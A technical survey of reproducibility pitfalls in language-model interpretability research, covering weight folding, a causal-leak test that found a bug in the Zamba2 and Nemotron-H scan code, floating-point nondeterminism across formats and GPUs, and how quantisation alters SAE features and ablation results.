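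Neither folded nor raw weights are more correct in general. The TransformerLens documentation recommends folded weights for direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to estimate its effect on each token's logit. With raw weights, this calculation leaves out the final LayerNorm's scale. The documentation recommends raw weights for comparisons with Hugging Face.

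TransformerLens has now changed its default. According to its migration guide, the new loader keeps the raw weights unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Someone who replaces only the loading call in an old script will therefore analyse different internal values. The function overwrites the weights in place, so getting the raw weights back requires reloading the model, and the documentation warns against calling the function twice.

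Folding is mathematically exact, but rounding introduces small errors when a computer does it. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, a tiny error can change which block a token goes to. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the logits of the library's version of Mixtral, one such model, differed from the original's with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision, and suggests skipping the weight processing to reduce the error.

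### Testing whether later tokens affect earlier ones

If wrapping makes Hugging Face's code the reference, that code needs a test other than comparison with itself. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on prefix invariance, a property that every left-to-right language model should have. If two inputs have the same tokens up to and including position t, every layer must produce the same values for both at position t, because those values must not depend on later tokens.

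The test needs two runs of the model:

1. Generate a random sequence of T tokens and copy it, changing only the last token.
2. Run the model on both sequences with caching turned off, and record every layer's output with hooks.
3. For each layer, find the largest difference between the two runs at any position except the last.
4. If a layer shows a difference above a tiny threshold, later tokens are affecting earlier ones, and the first such layer is where the leak begins.

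In correct code, the two runs normally do identical arithmetic on identical numbers at the earlier positions, so the difference there should be exactly zero. Kim and colleagues confirmed on four models that the results match bit for bit. A scan of a model with 135 million parameters took at most half a second on an ordinary processor.

The test was checked on 192 planted faults, made by altering one layer's output at a time in eight public models, in eight ways and at three depths. One alteration moved the layer's output one position earlier, and another added the average over all positions. The test identified the right layer in all 192 cases. Inspecting the attention mask, the setting that stops each position from attending to later ones, detected none of the faults. This was partly because the faults altered layer outputs and left the mask settings alone. But the method also has a real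 limitation, since two of the eight models have no attention mask to inspect.

The planted faults were strong, and weaker ones are harder to locate. On one model, LFM2-1.2B, faults at a tenth of the strength or less showed up three layers too late. Simpler methods can also detect leaks. On a subset of 96 faults, comparing only the final logits of the two runs detected every fault but could not locate them, while a gradient-based method matched the new test at both detection and location. A researcher who only needs to know whether a model leaks can therefore compare the logits without using hooks.

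### The faulty scan in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H

The test found a real fault in the code for two released models, Zamba2-1.2B from the company Zyphra and Nemotron-H-8B from NVIDIA. Both are hybrids that combine attention with state-space layers. A state-space layer moves through the text with a running state, a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens that partly decays with each new one. To save time, the code divides the text into chunks (256 tokens in Zamba2, 128 in Nemotron-H), processes each chunk, and then works out the state that each chunk should start with:

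starting state of chunk i = sum over earlier chunks j of (decay from j to i) × (state left by j)

The sum should run over j, the earlier chunks, but the faulty code runs it over i, the chunks that receive the state. In a simplified case with two chunks, if the first chunk leaves a state of 10, the second should start with 10, whatever tokens it contains. The faulty code multiplies 10 by a sum of decay factors that includes the decay across the second chunk. If that decay is 0.5, the second chunk starts with 10 × (1 + 0.5) = 15. Changing the chunk's last token might alter the decay to 0.4, and the starting state would become 14. Every position in the second chunk uses this starting state, so changing the last token affects all of them. The first chunk is unaffected because it always starts from zero.

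Kim and colleagues found that changing a later token altered the outputs at earlier positions in two models. In Zamba2, they changed the token at position 400 of a 512-token sequence, and the logits changed from position 256 onwards, by up to 0.011. In Nemotron-H, changing the last token had no effect on earlier positions in sequences of up to 128 tokens, but at 192 tokens the leak began at position 128 and the largest difference was 0.74. Replacing the faulty lines with the corresponding lines from the code for Mamba2, a related state-space model, reduced the difference to exactly zero in both models, which is strong evidence that those lines caused the leak. A randomly initialised Zamba2 leaked from the same position, so the fault is in the code, not the trained weights.

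They had predicted the Nemotron-H result before running the model. They read the six chunked scans in transformers 5.7.0 and found that four agreed with the Mamba2 version and two did not. The faulty lines in those two files are identical, so this is one error in two places and is little evidence of how common such errors are.

Two other models, Jamba-tiny and Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, showed differences of around 0.00001. A real leak should grow with the change that causes it, so Kim and colleagues changed a later input by varying amounts to tell leaks from rounding error. As the change grew 10,000-fold, Zamba2's response rose from about 0.000025 to 0.0075, while Granite's stayed around 0.000013. They therefore treated the Granite and Jamba results as rounding error.

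### Why the fault is easy to miss

Kim and colleagues ran their first survey of public models with 48-token sequences. A text that short fits into one chunk, so the code never passes a state between chunks and the faulty lines have no effect. Zamba2 would have passed at that length. They require the test sequence to be longer than the model's chunk size and any similar limit, such as the attention window in models that attend only to nearby tokens.

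Whether the faulty code runs also depends on the machine. State-space models in transformers can run through plain PyTorch code or fused GPU kernels from two optional packages. The faulty lines are in the plain code, which runs on CPUs and on GPU machines without those packages. Kim and colleagues couldn't build the packages in their setup, so they couldn't test whether the fused path has the same fault. If it doesn't, the same script could give different results on two machines with the same version of transformers, and a researcher might blame the hardware.

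The plain path may since have become more common. Version 5.15.0 of transformers, from August, made the kernels opt-in for models of this kind, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Hugging Face's notes.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face has corrected the fault. Kim and colleagues reported the Zamba2 case and submitted a fix, but the notes for versions 5.16.0 to 5.22.0 don't list it. Version 5.15.0 reorganised the library's linear-attention models, and version 5.18.0 rewrote the calculation in the Mamba2 chunked scan. Either change might have removed the fault from Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, but the notes don't mention this. Running the two-pass test on a sequence of several chunks would show whether an installed version still has the fault.

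According to the same notes, version 5.18.0 also fixed related problems in UMT5, whose decoder attention was not properly left-to-right, and Doge, which needed an explicit mask to keep its attention left-to-right. An earlier fix, described in SemanticDiff's *Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*, was for Qwen3.5. Some of that model's layers discarded their saved state when the program supplied several new tokens at once, so the logits at one position could depend on whether later tokens were in the same batch.

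### What a leak would do to a patching study

Suppose a researcher patches between two 512-token prompts that differ only in a name at position 400. In correct code, the two runs are identical at every earlier position, so patching a component at position 300 replaces a value with itself and has no effect. In the faulty Zamba2 code, the runs differ from position 256 onwards. Patching at position 300 can change the answer, and the researcher may conclude that a component there carries information about a name that has not yet appeared.

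This also gives patching studies an easy check. Patching at any position before the first difference between two prompts should have no effect beyond rounding. This no-op control tests the model code as well as the hook.

Researchers often feed in a whole multi-token answer and score all its tokens in one run. If later tokens affect earlier positions, part of the answer may influence the model's prediction of that answer and distort the score. This doesn't happen when the model generates the answer one token at a time, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

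The damage may be greater than the size of the leak suggests. In the simplified example, the second chunk started with 15 instead of 10 even before anyone changed a token. By the same arithmetic, a third chunk would receive only the second chunk's state and lose the first chunk's contribution. A researcher could then find that a state-space layer carries no information over long distances, even though the trained weights would carry it if run correctly. Kim and colleagues did not measure this.

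They also do not show that the fault overturned any published finding about a component, and there is no established case of this happening. A finding would be at risk only if the experiment used one of these two models, prompts longer than one chunk, and the plain PyTorch path. Much of the best-known patching work uses GPT-2 and prompts of a sentence or two, so this fault cannot affect it.

### Models that did not respond to their input

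Kim and colleagues nearly published three false passes. They tested three sizes of Falcon-H1, another hybrid model, and found a difference of exactly zero at every layer. As a positive control, they then planted the usual 24 faults in each of the same loaded models, and the test detected none of them.

The hooks were working, but the models produced the same output for different inputs. The vectors for two different tokens differed by only about 4 × 10⁻²³, so the two sequences were practically identical on entering the first layer. The models still loaded without an error, and their logits had plausible sizes and varied from position to position. Kim and colleagues did not find the cause, and they draw no conclusion about Falcon-H1 itself. When loaded later, the 1.5-billion-parameter version did respond to its input and showed no leak, but they call that result provisional because their fault-planting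 code didn't work on it.

They now accept a pass only if the same loaded copy of the model also passes the positive control. Intervention studies need the same precaution. On a model in this state, patching from one prompt to another would replace every value with an identical one, so every component would appear to have no effect. Zero ablation could still change the output, because it doesn't depend on a difference between prompts. A check that only confirms that interventions change the output, like the one in nnterp, could therefore pass as well. To catch the problem, a researcher has to change the prompt and confirm that the model's answer changes.

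## Do rounding differences between machines matter?

Two machines can run the same correct code on the same weights and still produce slightly different numbers, because computers round after almost every arithmetic step. These differences rarely change an average effect measured on fixed text. They matter much more when a result depends on a cut-off, text the model generates, or an intervention that the experimenter trains.

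### Why the order of addition changes a sum

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that sets the scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates rounding with three decimal digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 should give 1253.4, but only three digits fit, so the result becomes 1250.

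Because each addition rounds, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125, so anything below the midpoint of about 1.0039 rounds down to 1:

- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043, and 1 + 0.0043 rounds up to 1.0078125.
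- Large number early: 0.0016 + 1 rounds down to 1, and 1 + 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again.

In FP32, the standard 32-bit format, adding these three numbers in either order gives the same answer. Other sums still change with the order, but only in a much later digit.

### What changes the order

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual GPU programs (kernels) for running a language model fix the order of operations in advance. It therefore rejects the common explanation that rounding differences in the model's output come from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. To demonstrate, it provides a short script that repeats one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and gets the same bits each time.

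The order in which numbers are added depends on how many prompts are in the batch. With many prompts, each core can add up a whole row of numbers. With only a few, that would leave cores idle, so a kernel may split each row into pieces, add up the pieces on different cores and then combine the partial sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different values alone and in a batch of 32, even though each run repeats exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same mechanism in SGLang, a program for serving models, and SGLang's adoption of kernels whose order of addition does not depend on the batch.

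Different GPUs can use different kernels, and spreading a model over several GPUs splits the sums further. According to its documentation, PyTorch does not guarantee bit-identical results across releases or platforms, and a CPU and a GPU can give different results for identical inputs.

### Three number formats

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how much batching alone changes a model's output. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, at 32,640 token positions, first with one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. At each position, they recorded the gap between the two highest logits and how much batching changed that gap.

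| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Typical change in the gap (standard deviation) | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.000012 | 0 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.0105 | 45 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0837 | 320 |

The smallest non-zero change was 0.0625 in BF16 and 0.0078125 in FP16. These equal the gaps between neighbouring numbers from 8 to 16 in each format. The gap is 8 times larger in BF16 because FP16 has three more mantissa bits. In both formats, about half of the changes were exactly zero because the underlying error was too small to change the rounded value.

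The same ratio appears in the network's internal values. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied only the batch size for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. At the end of the prompt, these values typically changed by 0.5% to 1.3% in BF16 and by about an eighth as much in FP16. The error hardly grew from one layer to the next, so findings about late layers are only slightly more vulnerable to rounding differences than findings about early ones.

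FP16 can be less safe than BF16 because its smaller exponent limits it to numbers up to 65,504. Khatri found that Gemma-3-4B exceeded this limit, which turned its internal values into "not a number" at three of the four depths recorded. When FP16 works, it tends to stay closer to FP32 than BF16 does. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of text classifiers, switching from FP32 to FP16 changed none of 192 GPT-2 labels, while switching to BF16 changed two.

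### How far generated answers moved

In greedy decoding, the model always picks its most probable next token, so people often assume it will give the same answer every time. Yuan and colleagues tested this with four models on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

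The table gives their results for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. Each figure is a standard deviation across the 12 set-ups. For length, they calculated the standard deviation for each problem and then averaged these values.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
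| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write very long answers. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 9-point figure amounts to about three problems. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

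The answers diverge when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, while in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each generated word becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word can completely change the rest of the answer. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Short answers diverge too. Khatri found that changing the batch size in BF16 changed at least one of the first twenty generated tokens for 25% of prompts, while no prompt diverged in FP32.

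FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each to FP32 just before using it. Fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with this method, and it used 34% less memory than full FP32.

This noise also affects ablation studies that score generated answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation on MATH500 was 0.94 points in BF16. The 35-point drop on GSM8K that Bair and colleagues reported for a model in the same family is far too large to come from rounding, but a one-point drop on a similar benchmark could easily come from it.

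### Why averages on fixed text are safer

If the experimenter supplies the whole text and only reads the model's probabilities, an early rounding error cannot change the text that the model processes later. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models in BF16 on four types of GPU, 50 times per setting, batching each test prompt with other questions. They compared probabilities only up to where the runs' texts diverged. About 90% of the probabilities they recorded for the ten leading tokens varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

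Most of those probabilities were close to 0 or 1, where softmax compresses changes in the logits. Log-probability, the measure in many ablation studies, is only protected near 1. The table shows what happens when rounding raises one token's logit by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
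| 0.01 | 0.0110 | 0.0010 | 0.099 |
| 0.50 | 0.5250 | 0.0250 | 0.049 |
| 0.99 | 0.9909 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |

An unlikely answer shifts by almost the full 0.1, so rounding affects tasks the model usually gets wrong, such as the addition task in Huang's study, more than tasks it does well.

Averaging over prompts reduces the noise. Suppose the log-probability effect on each prompt has rounding noise of 0.084, the BF16 figure that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured for the logit gap. If the errors on different prompts are independent, the noise in an average over 200 prompts is 0.084/√200, or about 0.006 nats. That is negligible compared with the 0.412 nats that Huang measured for the five most important heads, but it is a fifth of the 0.029 nats for five random heads. In FP32, the noise would be about a millionth of a nat.

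Khatri's main experiment also supports the distinction between fixed and generated text. It applied probes, which are small classifiers, to a model's internal values and measured how often their classifications changed when the batch size or number format changed. At the end of the prompt, where the text was identical, 0.076% of classifications changed. At the twentieth generated token, 0.15% changed if the two runs had produced matching tokens at the positions checked, and 12.9% if they had not. Intervention studies change internal values instead of only reading them, but they have the same problem when the model generates its own text.

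Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average because changes from right to wrong largely offset changes from wrong to right. An ablation study can reveal such changes by also reporting how many prompts the model answered differently.

### Counts near a cut-off

A tiny rounding difference can change which heads fall within a cut-off. If the heads ranked fifth and sixth have effects of 0.0501 and 0.0500 nats, rounding can swap them. This changes the list of the "top five heads" and any later experiment that removes those five.

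Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, documents a case with SAEs trained on a toy network whose true features were known. Bal audited the 22 features that the network represented well. A true feature counted as recovered if some SAE feature pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 (1 means identical directions). A recovered feature counted as causally inert if the matching SAE feature never switched on when the true feature was present. The SAEs also applied a cut-off, keeping only the k largest activations for each input and setting the rest to zero.

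With k = 4, the SAE recovered all 22 features, two of them inert, and these counts stayed the same on different systems. With k = 13, a deliberately poor setting, the counts depended on the operating system:

| System | Features recovered | Recovered but inert |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 18 | 3 |
| Windows | 19 | 4 |

Both systems ran the same version of PyTorch, but the two builds used different compilers and mathematics libraries. The continuous measurements agreed to four decimal places. A single feature, with a cosine of 0.924, accounts for both changes. Bal attributes them to last-bit differences near the two cut-offs, but 0.924 is 0.024 above the cosine cut-off of 0.9, a gap much too large for one rounding error to explain. The pipeline trains the SAE from scratch on each system, so the difference probably grew during training.

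Another comparison in the same paper suggests that training can amplify small differences in arithmetic until they have an effect like that of a new random seed. Bal's first runs used several processor threads, which can change the order of addition. In those runs, the k = 13 SAEs recovered 11% of the 22 features on average over three random seeds. After Bal switched to a single-threaded, deterministic pipeline, the SAE recovered 82% (18 of 22). Bal says that the qualitative finding survived, and some well-matched features were inert both times, but the SAEs differed greatly in quality.

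### The same experiment on two GPUs

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found a similar problem when they added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small that stay inactive on ordinary test prompts. Some interventions then produced the expected answer only because they activated one of these pathways. Liu and Chen call these wrong-mechanism successes and tested several detectors for them.

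They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then repeated one configuration on a second GPU, an NVIDIA H20, with the same code, settings and random seed:

| Result | Original GPU | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful interventions | 1,024 | 853 |
| Wrong-mechanism successes | 246 (24%) | 66 (8%) |
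| AUROC among successes, earlier detector by Grant and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| AUROC among successes, Liu and Chen's detector | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| AUROC over all interventions, earlier detector | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| AUROC over all interventions, Liu and Chen's detector | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the last two rows, the detectors had the easier task of finding interventions in which a hidden pathway supplied more than half of the decision, whether or not the intervention succeeded. The table contains one result that barely depends on the machine and another that depends on it enough to change a researcher's conclusion. The earlier detector looks useful for judging successes on the first GPU but is close to guessing on the second.

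Rounding alone would not cause this gap if the interventions were fixed. Liu and Chen explain that the two machines produced different interventions because some of the edits use directions learned by gradient descent. The learned directions differed between the GPUs, as did the calculated sets of basis vectors. Saving the directions from one machine and loading them on the other would show how much of the gap remains when both use the same directions. The comparison covers only one run per machine, so it's unclear how much two runs on the same GPU would have differed. Liu and Chen now report results only as averages over many configurations, and their main conclusions held across three random seeds on the larger models.

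### What a bit-identical re-run establishes

A bit-identical re-run shows that the program is deterministic on that machine, but the program can still be wrong. Bal's first steering code always pushed an SAE feature in the positive direction, even when that feature matched the true feature with the opposite sign. A test with a known answer caught the mistake. In one test case, the code returned an effect of exactly 0.0 where the correct effect was positive, and it would have returned 0.0 on every re-run.

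Two of Bal's re-runs produced identical results but failed the file comparison because the program had saved its running time in the results file. Bal now promises identical files only in one fixed Linux environment. On other systems, Bal promises agreement to within one part in 10,000, except for the poor SAE's counts, which may differ by up to one.

Exact repetition is still useful because it shows whether an edit to the code has changed a result. It also rules out one possible explanation when two programs disagree. But requiring a second implementation to match bit for bit would reject many correct programs, since a different kernel or GPU can change the last digit.

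### Measuring the rounding floor

The rounding floor is the amount by which a result moves when nothing changes except the arithmetic. A researcher can measure it with the unmodified model, adapting Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's procedure:

1. Run every prompt alone and record the log-probability of the correct answer.
2. Run every prompt alone again. The results should match exactly, and any difference means that something varies from run to run.
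3. Run the same prompts in batches of several sizes and record how much each prompt's result and the overall average move.
4. Repeat in BF16, FP16 and FP32, and on a second type of GPU if one is available. Start from the same stored weights each time, because rounding the weights themselves slightly changes the model, as quantisation does.
5. Repeat with the intervention switched on, and record how much the effect size, the ranking of components and any counts change.

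The last step is necessary because ablation may spread the model's probability more evenly across answers, and so produce more near-ties than in the intact model.

A floor of zero can result from the particular sequence length and batch size tested. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no differences in BF16 for sequences of 512 tokens at any of three batch sizes. At 384 tokens, more than half of the positions changed in batches of 8 and 16, but none did in batches of 32. The test should therefore use the study's own prompt lengths and more than one batch size.

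The published results on batch size conflict, so they don't provide a rule that could replace the measurement. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with smaller batches, Fu and colleagues saw more with larger ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical change barely depended on batch size between 2 and 64.

Comparing formats also helps to distinguish rounding from a bug. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's data, the typical change fell by a factor of 8 from BF16 to FP16, and by a factor of about 870 from FP16 to FP32. If two programs apply the same fixed intervention to the same text and differ by 0.05 nats in FP32, rounding is very unlikely to be the cause. Huang's misplaced hook, which changed the result for a typical head by 0.067 nats, would still cause a discrepancy in FP32 because it edits the wrong numbers in any format.

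## Does a finding made on a quantised model hold at full precision?

Quantisation rounds a model's stored weights. This rounding is much coarser than the rounding that happens during a calculation, which doesn't change the stored weights. Researchers accept the loss of precision to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight but about 4 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a consumer graphics card. "Full precision" here means the original weights, usually in a 16-bit format.

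The evidence suggests that broad findings from a good 4-bit model also hold at full precision. Exact lists of heads or features are less reliable, and very few studies have tested either kind of finding with interventions.

### Rounding four weights to 4 bits

A 4-bit integer can take 16 values, from −8 to 7. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, works like this for the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.04:

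1. Divide the largest absolute weight, 0.70, by 7. The result, 0.1, is the step size.
2. Divide every weight by the step size, which gives 7, −3.2, 1.4 and 0.4.
3. Round to whole numbers and store them with the step size: 7, −3, 1 and 0.
4. To run the model, multiply by the step size again. The weights are now 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.

Suppose these weights multiply the inputs 1, 1, 2 and 5. The original output is 0.70 − 0.32 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.86, and the 4-bit output is 0.70 − 0.30 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.60. With 8 bits, where the integers go up to 127, the output would be 0.85.

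Ablating the fourth input by setting it to zero lowers the original model's output by 0.20. It doesn't change the 4-bit model's output, because quantisation has turned the fourth weight into zero. The finding that this input has no effect is therefore true of the 4-bit model but doesn't hold for the original, even though both measurements are correct.

A quantised model computes a different function from the original, so switching between their weights files changes the quantity being estimated. Two correct programs can then disagree about an attention head because it matters more in one model than in the other. Huang's misplaced hook, by contrast, gives a wrong answer at any precision. Re-running the experiment on the same quantised model can't show that a finding is true only of that model, because the rounded weights are the same every time.

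### The main methods

Readers will mostly meet four methods:

- Round-to-nearest works as above. Versions differ in how many weights share a step size, for example a whole row of a matrix or a group of 128. One large weight makes the step too coarse for all the small weights that share it.
- GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded, so that the layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible.
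- AWQ uses sample text to find the input channels with large values, and scales up their weights before rounding so that they lose less precision.
- NF4 uses 16 unevenly spaced levels, which are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

The group size can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested eight models on 22 tasks. At full precision, the models scored between 0.30 and 0.57. Round-to-nearest at 4 bits, with one step size per row, lowered the average score by 0.151. Using one step size per group of 128 weights regained 0.095, and applying GPTQ or AWQ with those groups added only about 0.02 more. GPTQ's scores varied by 4% to 24% with the choice of sample text, while AWQ's varied by at most 2%.

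"Llama at 4 bits" therefore doesn't identify a single model. A paper has to report the quantisation method, the group size, any sample text, and whether the program quantises the activations (the values passing between layers) as well as the weights.

### SAE features blur before they disappear

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether SAE features still respond to the same text after quantisation. Duan kept an SAE trained on the full-precision model fixed, and ran the same tokens through the original model and through copies with weights rounded to between 8 and 4 bits. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation across all tokens between its activations in the original model and in each copy. Duan classed features with a correlation above 0.9 as survived, those from 0.5 to 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged. The percentage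 in each class is calculated over features that were active on more than one token in a thousand.

| Bits | Pythia-70M: survived | Pythia-70M: damaged | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Gemma-2-2B: degraded | Gemma-2-2B: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
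| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 6 bits, 48.7% of Gemma's features were degraded and none were damaged. The median correlation was 0.903, almost exactly at the cut-off for survival, so many of the degraded features probably missed it only narrowly. On Pythia at 6 bits, lowering the cut-off to 0.8 raises survival from 62% to 80%, and raising it to 0.95 lowers survival to 44%. Survival clearly declines with fewer bits, but any single percentage depends heavily on the cut-off.

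Survival also varied with depth. In Pythia, 99.95% of features survived 6-bit rounding at layer 2, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. In Gemma, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived 6-bit rounding, compared with only 5% in the bottom quarter. A finding about a feature that fires strongly is therefore more likely to hold across precisions than one about a feature that fires weakly.

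Another reason for caution about the Gemma figures is that Duan's unquantised model predicted text unusually badly. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 459 on short blocks of text and 46 with longer context. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured 8.73 for the same model on the same collection of text. The cause of the gap is unknown, but a perplexity of 46 suggests that Duan's copy was not running normally. This also weakens Duan's headline result, that 7-bit rounding improved Gemma's perplexity while degrading 18.7% of its features. The Pythia results don't have this problem and show the same decline.

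Duan uses plain round-to-nearest with one step size per output channel, which is also harsher than the methods most people use at 4 bits. The study includes no interventions, so it doesn't show how much the effect of ablating a feature changes when its correlation drops to 0.7.

### Why the number of dead neurons barely changed

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that quantisation caused no drastic change. One measure was the number of dead neurons, whose activation stays at or near zero across a whole dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits (NF4). Phi-2's first layer was just as stable, at about 21.5%. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, no more than 0.05% of neurons were dead at any precision in the layers tested, so those models provide little evidence either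 way.

This is compatible with Duan's result because a neuron or feature can change its behaviour a great deal without dying. Suppose a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 2, 4 and 6 before quantisation and 2, 0, 6 and 4 afterwards. Its average activation is unchanged, but the correlation between the two sets of activations is only 0.6. Duan's measure would class the feature as degraded, while a count of dead units would stay the same. Even when that count is unchanged, different neurons may be dead.

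Singh and Sajjad's other counts, which are closer to what ablation studies measure, changed more. They used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's answers, and counted the neurons that scored above 80% of their layer's maximum. In Mistral-7B's first layer, this count fell from 513 at 16 bits to 142 at 4 bits. In Phi-2, the total across three layers rose from 966 to 1,104.

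### Rankings hold, but lists of top heads change

In *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) ranked attention heads by how much attention each gives to the first token of a text. They compared the whole rankings before and after NF4 quantisation, and then took the top 10%.

| Model | Rank correlation, all heads | Top heads that stayed in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.980 | 26 of 34 |
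| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.990 | 30 of 34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 46 of 52 |

About a quarter of the first model's top heads changed, despite a correlation of 0.98. Small changes in score, such as those from rounding noise, can make heads near the cut-off swap places. The high overall correlation also hides disagreement within individual layers, because it partly reflects large differences between layers. Within layer 22 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation was only 0.033, so the two rankings of that layer's heads were almost unrelated.

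Attention to the first token is not a causal effect, and a ranking by ablation could be more stable or less.

### The same ablation at 16, 4 and 2 bits

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, repeating one ablation at three precisions. They quantised Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and asked it for facts such as a person's place of birth. They zeroed the vector at one layer and one token position at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They used only prompts that the original model answered correctly and the 4-bit model got wrong.

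Like the original, the 4-bit model depended on the last token of the subject's name, at similar layers. The effects were smaller, but this may partly be because they were measured in plain probability, where the same proportional drop looks smaller when the starting probability is lower.

At 2 bits, the pattern became diffuse. The ablation alone can't explain why, because the 2-bit model already gave the right answer almost no probability, so there was very little to remove. Zhou and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing. When they patched full-precision values into the 4-bit model at the subject's last token, it often recovered the right answer. The 2-bit model did not respond to the same patch. When they quantised only the first two layers of Llama to 2 bits, accuracy fell from 100% to 41.65% on prompts that the 4-bit model had answered correctly.

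Researchers have concluded that quantisation fails in two ways. In signal degradation, typical of 4 bits, the model computes in roughly the same way but with more noise. In computation collapse, which they saw at 2 bits, the components stop working properly. An ablation study of a collapsed model would reveal almost nothing about the full-precision model.

This is evidence that findings about layers and positions made at 4 bits also hold at 16. However, Zhou and colleagues compared the patterns by eye and did not calculate how closely they matched. Zeroing a whole vector also deletes everything the model has built up at that token, so it can't show whether the same individual heads matter at both precisions. Nobody seems to have published a head-by-head ablation repeated at several bit-widths, though one may exist.

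### Restoring precision to chosen layers

Another approach is to quantise the whole model and then restore some components to their original precision. If the important components are also the ones that quantisation damages, restoring them should recover the model's lost performance.

Hu and Ramachandran tested this on nine models. They rounded every layer to 4 bits, raised one layer at a time to 8 bits, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. Activation patching had marked the first and last layers as the most important for the models' predictions. Restoring both recovered at most 13% of the loss in six of the nine models, and 2.2% in Llama-3-8B. Mistral-7B was the main exception, at 55.5%. On average, it took about half of a model's layers to recover 75% of the loss, even when the researchers chose the most helpful layers first.

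A layer can be essential at both precisions and still lose little from rounding, so that restoring its precision gains little. The experiment therefore separates a layer's importance from the damage quantisation does to it, without showing that different layers become important after quantisation. Keeping the layers of interest at 8 bits isn't enough to make a 4-bit model safe for interpretability, because the inputs to those layers may already have changed.

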